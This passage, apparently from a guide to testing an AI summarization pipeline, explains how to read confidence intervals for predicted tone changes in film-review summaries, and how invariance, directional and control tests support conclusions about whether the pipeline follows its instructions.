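The 95% interval supports more precise conclusions than "pass" or "fail". With a predicted fall of 17 points and an accurate measure of tone, the possibilities include:

| Interval for the fall in tone | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 14 to 20 | The response is close to the prediction |
| 1.4 to 12.6 | The summaries respond, but too little |
| −3 to 4 | There is little or no response |
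| −4 to 20 | There were too few runs to tell |

If the response is close to the prediction and the control edits have little effect, the developer can conclude that, for films and edits like those in the test, the tone follows the balance of reviews. This doesn't show that the pipeline counted anything. To conclude that the tone depends on the count, the developer also needs to see the tone change when the replay changes only the count. A pass on an invariance test means little unless the pipeline also passes the directional tests.

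A failed test shows that something is wrong with the edit, the measurement or the pipeline. Once the human checks and the control edits have ruled out the first two, the developer can conclude that the pipeline doesn't reliably do what its instructions require. One well-checked film is enough to establish this, but the developer needs a representative sample of films to estimate how often the pipeline fails. A failed test also doesn't show whether the model ignored an instruction or followed it incorrectly.
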